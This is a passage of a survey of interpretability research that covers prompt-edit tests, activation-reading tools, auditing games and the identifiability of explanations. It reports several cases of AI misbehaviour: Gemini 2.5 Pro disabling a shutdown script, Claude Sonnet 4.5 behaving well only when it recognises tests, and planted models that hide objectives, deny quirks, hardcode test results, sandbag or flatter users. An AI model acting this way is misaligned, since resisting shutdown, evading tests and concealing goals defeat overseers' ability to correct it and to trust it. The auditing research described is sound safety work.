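To test explanations on more varied behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. **Sample:** run the target model on a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen:** have another model read the responses, flag unexpected behaviour, and write a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
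3. **Investigate:** have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new responses each time, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify:** have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the target model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) can therefore return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it returns 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma misstated it in only 1 of 30.

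Further edits tested more specific versions of the explanation and some rivals.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |

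The error persists without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code doesn't cause it. The results for "upper" and "lower" support the broader explanation that names suggesting a range mislead Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that prompt edits can test, and they don't claim to know how the network processes the names.

The same procedure can expose misleading reasoning without a planted hint. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as a reason. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

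Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the agent's written explanations as correct, because many probably contain errors or omit important causes. Their evaluation uses only the measured effects of the edits. Each claim they test says that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they discard claims in between. Discarding these makes it less likely that chance leads to a wrong label, since with 30 responses before and 30 after an edit, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to about 13 points.

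The false claims are plausible, since the agent thought each one worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims if the mechanism was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect did not recur when another agent repeated the edit. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three interpretability tools. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the features active in it. All three had helped investigators in auditing games, where researchers train a behaviour into a model for others to uncover.

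A predictor model read a conversation transcript and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of one tool. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
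|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for a model that reasons before it answers, and for the full set of claims without the quality filters. Using the tools more did not help, and neither did having another AI model work overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

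The tools did influence the predictors. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The NLA made Opus more likely to expect that an edit would have no effect, which helped on false claims about as much as it hurt on true ones.

In individual cases, the NLA's descriptions led Opus to both correct and incorrect predictions. Gemma once wrongly described decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation throughout, but never decompilers, and Opus correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake if the code appeared alone. In another case, Gemma filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default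 would make no difference.

To learn why the tools failed to help, Karvonen and colleagues looked for NLA outputs that explicitly described the edited feature as a cause of the behaviour. They found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Applying the NLA to every token of the transcript raised this to only 1.2%. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor, which still had to infer whether one caused the other. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by only 0.001.

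These results cover only tools that read activations, not patching or other interventions. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors edit the prompt or the activations, because either would have amounted to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. No one knows the best achievable score either, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit.

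Anyone who can run the model can get the answer by running it on the changed input, so doing well on this test would not by itself make a tool useful. The test is a proxy for cases where the input cannot be edited cleanly. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviours they tested are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and that a model might represent more sophisticated behaviour in a way that tools can read more easily. However, they do not find failure on simple behaviours encouraging for harder ones, and they advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

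### Causes that a model can guess without the tool

Tools might still help researchers think of explanations to test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a published study had used an NLA to find the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible causes, repeating this ten times per case.

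| Behaviour | Published cause | First guess right (4.1 / 4.5) | Among first three guesses (4.1 / 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 9 / 3 | 10 / 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong output | The model had worked out the answer itself | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had a rhyme word in mind before starting the second line | 2 / 7 | 8 / 10 |
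| Keeps giving a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | It had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 / 6 | 10 / 10 |

Both models had finished training before the NLA study appeared, so they can't have learned the causes from it. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. Even when a list of five guesses includes the correct one, the other four must still be ruled out. This supports the view of Karvonen and colleagues that capable models can usually think of roughly the right explanation, and that it is harder to determine which explanation is right. They think tools remain useful for other kinds of search, such as scanning many transcripts for something unusual.

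### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict the effects of prompt edits on their own behaviour. Each model received one of its own transcripts, followed by a claim about the effect of an edit, and had to answer yes or no. The training used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B.

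Both models also improved on hint tests, which they had not trained on. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model still predicted only 11% of the changes that occurred. On new claims from CHIVE, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which was given the same transcripts but had no special training.

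Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than with the transcript alone, because the explanations confidently described specific edits and their effects and were often wrong. The measured value of an explanation therefore depends on which predictor uses it.

A model that predicts itself well may have privileged access, information about its internal state that an outsider lacks. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. If a model had privileged access, it should have predicted itself better than the other model did. In both cases, the other model did equally well.

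This doesn't rule out privileged access in general. Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) found it with the same two models in the narrower hint setting, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when the behaviours are diverse, it may appear only after more training. But the result from Karvonen and colleagues gives no reason to trust a model's account of its own behaviour over that of an equally well-informed observer.

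### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

The demand for prediction also applies to explanations of a model's internals. In a position paper, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three conditions that interpretability claims must meet before anyone can use them to judge a model:

- **Falsifiable:** a suitable test could prove the claim wrong.
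- **Reproducible:** researchers find the same mechanism again when they repeat the analysis, and the interpretation also holds on unfamiliar inputs.
- **Predictive:** the claim specifies what the model should do under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

A translation example illustrates why an explanation needs to predict what a model does on changed inputs. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then be responding to doctors or to men. Both interpretations fit every training example, and repeating the analysis on similar examples would not separate them. A sentence about a female doctor would, because the neuron should be active there only if it responds to doctors. The difference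 matters because the model would be biased if the neuron responded to doctors, but not if it responded to men.

Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
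| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements from a position paper, and at least one is open to challenge, because attention patterns have successfully predicted how small models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule is the count test from the balanced-parentheses study. The nesting rule adds the running test, here read from the left, so closing parentheses may never outnumber opening ones.

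All the models classified familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy, so their accuracy on those strings did not show which rule they had learned. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a smaller group classified strings by their first symbol alone.

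Li and colleagues wanted to predict these results from the models' internals on familiar strings. They examined which positions each attention head attends to from the end of a string, where the model classifies the string. Some heads consistently distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Only the nesting rule depends on this difference, so they expected models with such a head to follow that rule.

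They were usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. The head was less useful for finding all the models that rejected most of the strings, since only 68% of them had it.

Li and colleagues also compared the head with a simpler predictor based only on training settings, such as the number of layers. On new models trained with familiar settings, the simple predictor did better, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.85. When they held out all models trained with a particular combination of settings, the simple predictor's score dropped to 0.54, close to guessing, while the head still scored 0.73. The attention pattern therefore carried some information about the learned rule that researchers could not get from the training settings.

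The next experiment tested whether the models use these patterns to apply the rule. Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Some heads had always attended to violations, the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the intervention, as we would expect if the heads help to apply it. Other heads, called "sign-matching" heads, attend to violations only when the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Models with these heads followed the rule more closely after the intervention, which suggests that the pattern worked against the rule even though it predicted it.

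This reversal appears when the researchers classify the heads by what they do on the unfamiliar strings. When they classify them by what they do on the familiar strings instead, removing the attention patterns tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. Some heads behave differently on the two sets, including a quarter of the sign-matching heads, which switch to attending to violations on unfamiliar strings. The strongest evidence that a pattern can predict a rule while opposing it therefore comes from patterns observed on the test strings, although the patterns on familiar strings were enough to make the prediction.

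Li and colleagues got a less dramatic result on a second task, in which 79 larger transformers turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses the sentence structure moves "does" to the front, while one that uses the first auxiliary verb moves "doesn't". Heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary verb on familiar sentences again predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones, but disabling their attention pattern changed almost nothing.

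A feature can predict behaviour without causing it if both result from the same training. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. A doctor can use this link without believing that hair colour causes the differences.

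Finding such a link requires many comparable cases. Li and colleagues found one by training hundreds of small models on tasks where they knew the possible rules, which nobody can do for a single large language model.

An intervention that has little effect can also mislead. Forcing the heads to attend equally lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even in models where it had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter.

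Prompt edits and attention patterns therefore support different kinds of prediction. The randomNum experiments show that Gemma's error depends on the parameter names, so we know how to prevent it, but they don't identify anything inside the network. We can use the attention patterns inside the network to predict which rule it will follow, but not to work out how to change that rule. For example, removing the sign-matching patterns to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

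## The view that the explanation must beat cheaper methods at a practical task

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is worth the effort if it helps someone do a task better than they could by prompting the model or reading what it writes. They treat comparison with such methods as the main test of interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested tools that read activations against a predictor that had only the transcript.

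Neel Nanda and his team argued for this view in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made.

### Tasks as a check on research

The team recommends choosing a long-term goal and then a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

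Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, this model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers then used a technique called steering. They computed a direction associated with recognising a test from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs, which had been developed over years, did no better.

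In another case, the team used no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this result as a reason to stop investigating. The explanation identifies no component or algorithm, so it would fail most of the standards in the earlier sections. It meets the pragmatic standard because it led to a fix that finding a circuit would not have improved.

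The pragmatic standard can therefore reject a true explanation. An account of the attention heads behind Gemini's confusion might be correct in every detail and still not be worth the effort.

The team's work on SAEs shows why they distrust measures without a task. For much of 2024 they tried to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they couldn't say what a slightly smaller error was good for. They learned more from tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but the prediction was mostly false. SAEs were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

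### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He argues that researchers often can't determine what a model is doing from its behaviour alone, especially if it may be scheming. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger would reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

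He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working, just as a programmer who changes settings until an error disappears can't tell when it will return. Someone who understands why the method works has a better chance of predicting that a change will break it.

Gao counters that progress towards full understanding can be measured. Researchers can use causal scrubbing, or a stricter successor, and make the test stricter as their explanations improve. The strictest measures he can think of give every existing technique a score of zero, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. As a sign of progress, he points out that the 26-head indirect-object circuit left out the MLPs, whereas his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels.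 However, his team found these small circuits in models trained to have few connections. He guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models, but that remains to be shown.

One commenter replied that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter saw little reason to call the approach ambitious if Gao would settle for good heuristic arguments. Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that developers who correct models whenever an interpretability tool flags a problem give the models an incentive to evade the tool, while a deeper understanding might let developers repair the fault itself.

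The main disagreement is about what will still work on future models. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and doubts that anyone can tell which basic findings will transfer to very different systems. The SAE probes' failure is evidence against the idea that a more interpretable method automatically generalises better, though a list of SAE features is far from the causal account that Gao wants.

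Joshi and colleagues, who sort claims by the causal evidence they need, raise the more specific concern that a tool may do well on a task by picking up a correlation that happens to hold in the models tested. Researchers who don't know what the tool's success depends on can't say where it will fail. Auditing games have since provided examples of this problem.

### Auditing games

For an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, called a model organism, and often also train the model to deny it. Because they know what they planted, they can tell whether the investigators are right.

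In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of human investigators discovered the aim. SAEs were one of several techniques used, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed. The teams couldn't repeat the investigation without SAEs for comparison, because they already knew the answer.

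In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared techniques for extracting secrets from models trained to keep them, such as the user's gender or a word that the model may only hint at. For two kinds of secret, the best technique needed no access to the model's internals. The investigator wrote the first words of the model's answer, or had the model write the user's next message, and extracted the secret more than 90% of the time. Tools that read activations also beat plain questioning, but by less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it.

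In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either fictional documents that describe it or example conversations that display it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The stronger way taught the model both to imitate answers without confessions and to avoid confessing.

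The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
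| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. The technique helped only when another model generated many varied prompts for it. Without that help, the investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs.

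The effect of tools that read or alter activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four points on both types.

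Some individual successes were large. Without extra tools, the investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper, worked in 15 runs.

A tool can also reveal the right evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty did more harm, since the steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the investigator wasted effort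 pursuing.

However, ordinary questioning is not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which investigators without access to the models' internals failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

### Separating inside information from better questions

In the AI-regulation example, the SAE helped by suggesting what to ask, and the model's answers then revealed the behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this an elicitation confounder. If an investigator could have found a behaviour by questioning alone, success with a tool doesn't show that the tool supplied information from inside the network.

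They express this as a limit on how much a tool can help:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^{*}(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^{*}(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

$\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's decision $Y$ on a new input $X$, given a set of observed decisions $D$, the model's explanation of itself $V$, and possibly the tool's output $W$. The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what $X$, $D$ and $V$ already reveal. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. A real investigator might still benefit, because the tool could draw attention to something they had overlooked in $D$ or $V$.

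Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a random decision rule based on one to four of these facts. To control what questioning could reveal, they also trained a third of the models to explain their rule correctly and a third to explain a false rule based on other facts. The rest learned no explanation.

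An AI investigator saw ten decisions by a model, sometimes with the model's explanation or the output of one tool for the same inputs. It then wrote a rule, which another AI model used to predict further decisions.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
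| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of about two points either way. When the models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations were at least as useful as any tool. Otherwise, the best tools were gradients, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision, and relevance patching, a related method. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next tokens, did not reliably help, and neither did SAEs or circuit tracing.

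A simple program with no access to the internals tried many decision trees and took a vote among those that fit the ten decisions. On the models that explained themselves falsely, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching, the best tool. However, the program relied on knowledge of the rule's form, which a real auditor would not have.

Relevance patching has a clearer advantage in identifying which facts matter. For models without an explanation, its F1 score for naming the right facts, which penalises both wrong and missing ones, was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for the investigator with the ten decisions alone. Much of this advantage disappeared in the predictions because the investigator also had to work out the exact cut-offs, such as the price above which the model refuses to buy.

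Zhong and colleagues also found that, in the car-buying models, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores. The logit-lens scores depended mostly on which fact it was, whether or not the model used it. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that their tools usually described what was in the transcript without identifying the cause. When Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent search for a better method for about a day, it tried 78 variants and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

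### How the planting affects the result

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training an existing model on a small dataset that covers little else. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues compared the activations of such models with those of the originals and found that the average difference often revealed the subject of the new training. Amplifying this difference often made the model produce text that revealed the behaviour. A tool may therefore succeed in an auditing game by detecting a trace of the training.

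Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training.

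The tools still gave very different results for different variants. Activation oracles identified the quirk about 41% of the time on average in the trained models, but only about 11% of the time when the quirk had been part of the original training. They averaged 16% on "student" models, which learned a quirk only by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it, and about 6% when the imitated model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the activations that the student doesn't inherit.

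There is no simple correction for this, because the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated data makes a behaviour harder to read from the activations. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons with activation oracles, and found that mixing lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the data for the baking quirk hardly changed the results, so chance in training doesn't seem to explain the differences between methods.

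Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models from Pando. The models followed their decision rules but had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rules in the models whose general abilities improved most, so damage to the models may partly explain its poor results in Pando.

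Damage to a model doesn't always make a behaviour harder to find, though. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in medical models. A tool similar to the logit lens found more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept better conversational ability. These are correlations, and other differences between the models may explain them.

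### Behaviours that nobody planted

Success in an auditing game is weak evidence that a tool will find a behaviour that arose by itself in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours to be harder to detect the earlier a model acquires them, because their traces will be more mixed up with everything else the model learned. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on natural behaviours and none improved predictions, which gives this concern some support.

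The cheaper methods may look better than they should for the same reason. In AuditBench, text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents, where continuing a document reproduces the form of the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Having it write the user's messages exposed this, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. A behaviour that didn't come from a special data set might not leave such clues, so the games don't show whether questioning or interpretability would work better on it.

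Many of the best results also depend on comparing the altered model with the model as it was before the quirk was planted. A researcher who plants a quirk always has that earlier model, but an auditor of a released model often has no version that differs only in lacking the suspected behaviour. Activation oracles and the logit lens generally did worse when Szablewski and colleagues used them with only the altered model.

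Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways. This would expose tools that work only on one kind of trace, but every model in such a test would still have a planted behaviour. Nanda's team includes finding a model organism's hidden goal among its example tasks, but holds studies of artificial models to a higher standard because the results may reflect quirks that don't generalise.

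With a natural behaviour, investigators also have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Gemini's resistance to shutdown was an easy case, because the team could edit the suspected cause in the prompt and see the behaviour stop. The 8% rate of misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to interpret. It may be what the model would do if it didn't recognise the test, or the steering may have produced some of it as a side effect, as steering towards honesty produced false confessions in AuditBench. Google DeepMind acknowledges that telling these two possibilities apart is a central difficulty of the task.

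## Whether the tests single out one explanation

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers have to rely on how well an explanation does in tests. A test can reject many bad explanations and still leave several that contradict each other. Researchers then can't tell which one is right, even if all of them score perfectly.

Statisticians would say that the evidence fails to identify the explanation. Suppose a baker sells 200 loaves on an ordinary day and 250 on days when she both advertises and cuts her prices. If the two effects simply add up, then

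$$a + d = 50,$$

where $a$ is the effect of the advertisement and $d$ the effect of the discount. The advertisement might account for all 50 extra loaves, half of them or none. Another thousand such days would make the figure of 50 more exact but would not help the baker divide it. To do that, she could advertise on a day with normal prices, or she could assume something about one of the effects, for example that her advertisements never sell bread by themselves.

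An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one consistent with the evidence and the stated assumptions. Circuit searches are unstable partly because they use a limited sample of prompts. Larger samples can reduce that part of the instability, but they can't make an explanation identifiable.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them all. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses to compute XOR, and which neurons carry them out.

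They searched in two ways. First, for each possible circuit, they deleted everything outside it and kept the circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed into it. Second, they started from a formula for XOR, tried placing its intermediate values in different sets of neurons, and kept the placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

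The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second search tried only two formulas but found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Preferring the simplest explanation did not reduce the number to one.

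These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas of limited depth, and the swap test rejected 52 of them. The four that passed could be placed in the network in 12 ways in total. One uses the values "at least one input is on" and "not both are on". Another places the opposite values, "neither input is on" and "both are on", in the same two neurons, so the two formulas differ only in which activation level the researcher calls 1. The other two formulas are related in the same way. A more substantial ambiguity remains, because either of two neurons can serve as the location of "at least one input is on".

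In the same network, one circuit has 24 readings, and some of these also describe the same facts in different words. One neuron's activation falls as more inputs are on. If the cutoff between high and low is −0.003, the neuron is high unless both inputs are on. If the cutoff is 0.321, it is high only when neither is on. A second neuron allows the same choice. In half of the readings, the first neuron is read as "not both" and the second as "neither", and in the other half it is the reverse. A description with three levels (none, one or both) would cover all of these, but the study allowed only yes-or-no values.

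Networks that are larger or trained on more tasks may be easier to explain, but the evidence is mixed. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues concede that language models are very different from these networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

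### Alignments flexible enough to fit any algorithm

To run the swap test, researchers need a map from the model's activations to the values in the proposed algorithm. Most studies use linear maps, such as the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS), but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, researchers can map any neural network to any algorithm if any map is allowed.

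A flexible map can make two different explanations fit the same network, even one with a single hidden neuron. Suppose the neuron holds $h = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the network outputs 1 if $h$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which gives XOR. One researcher claims that the network first computes AND and OR, then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another claims that it first computes "only $x_1$ is on" and "only $x_2$ is on", then outputs 1 if either is true. Each researcher uses a lookup table to match the values of $h$ to the values of the variables in their explanation.

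| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$) | $h$ | Output | First map (AND, OR) | Second map (only $x_1$, only $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| No input | 4 | 0 | 1, 0 | Unused |
| No input | 1.5 | 1 | Unused | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first researcher swaps the AND value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). The result should have AND = 1 and OR = 0, a combination that no input produces. The map can assign it any unused activation that gives the right output, such as $h = 4$. The second researcher can do the same with $h = 1.5$. Both get an IIA of 100%, although the network only adds two numbers and checks whether the sum falls within a range.

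The trick works because $h$ is different for every input, so a lookup table can extract any fact about the input, and because both outputs have spare activations. A linear map could not do this here, because a single neuron has only one direction to swap. Swapping AND would mean swapping all of $h$. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the network would then output 1, but the first algorithm predicts 0.

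Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. Linear maps keep the test demanding, but they are appropriate only if the network encodes its information linearly. If nonlinear maps are allowed, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a gain in accuracy. The proof means that an IIA score is evidence for an algorithm only in combination with an assumption about how the network encodes values. It doesn't show that results obtained with linear maps are wrong.

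### Findings in random networks

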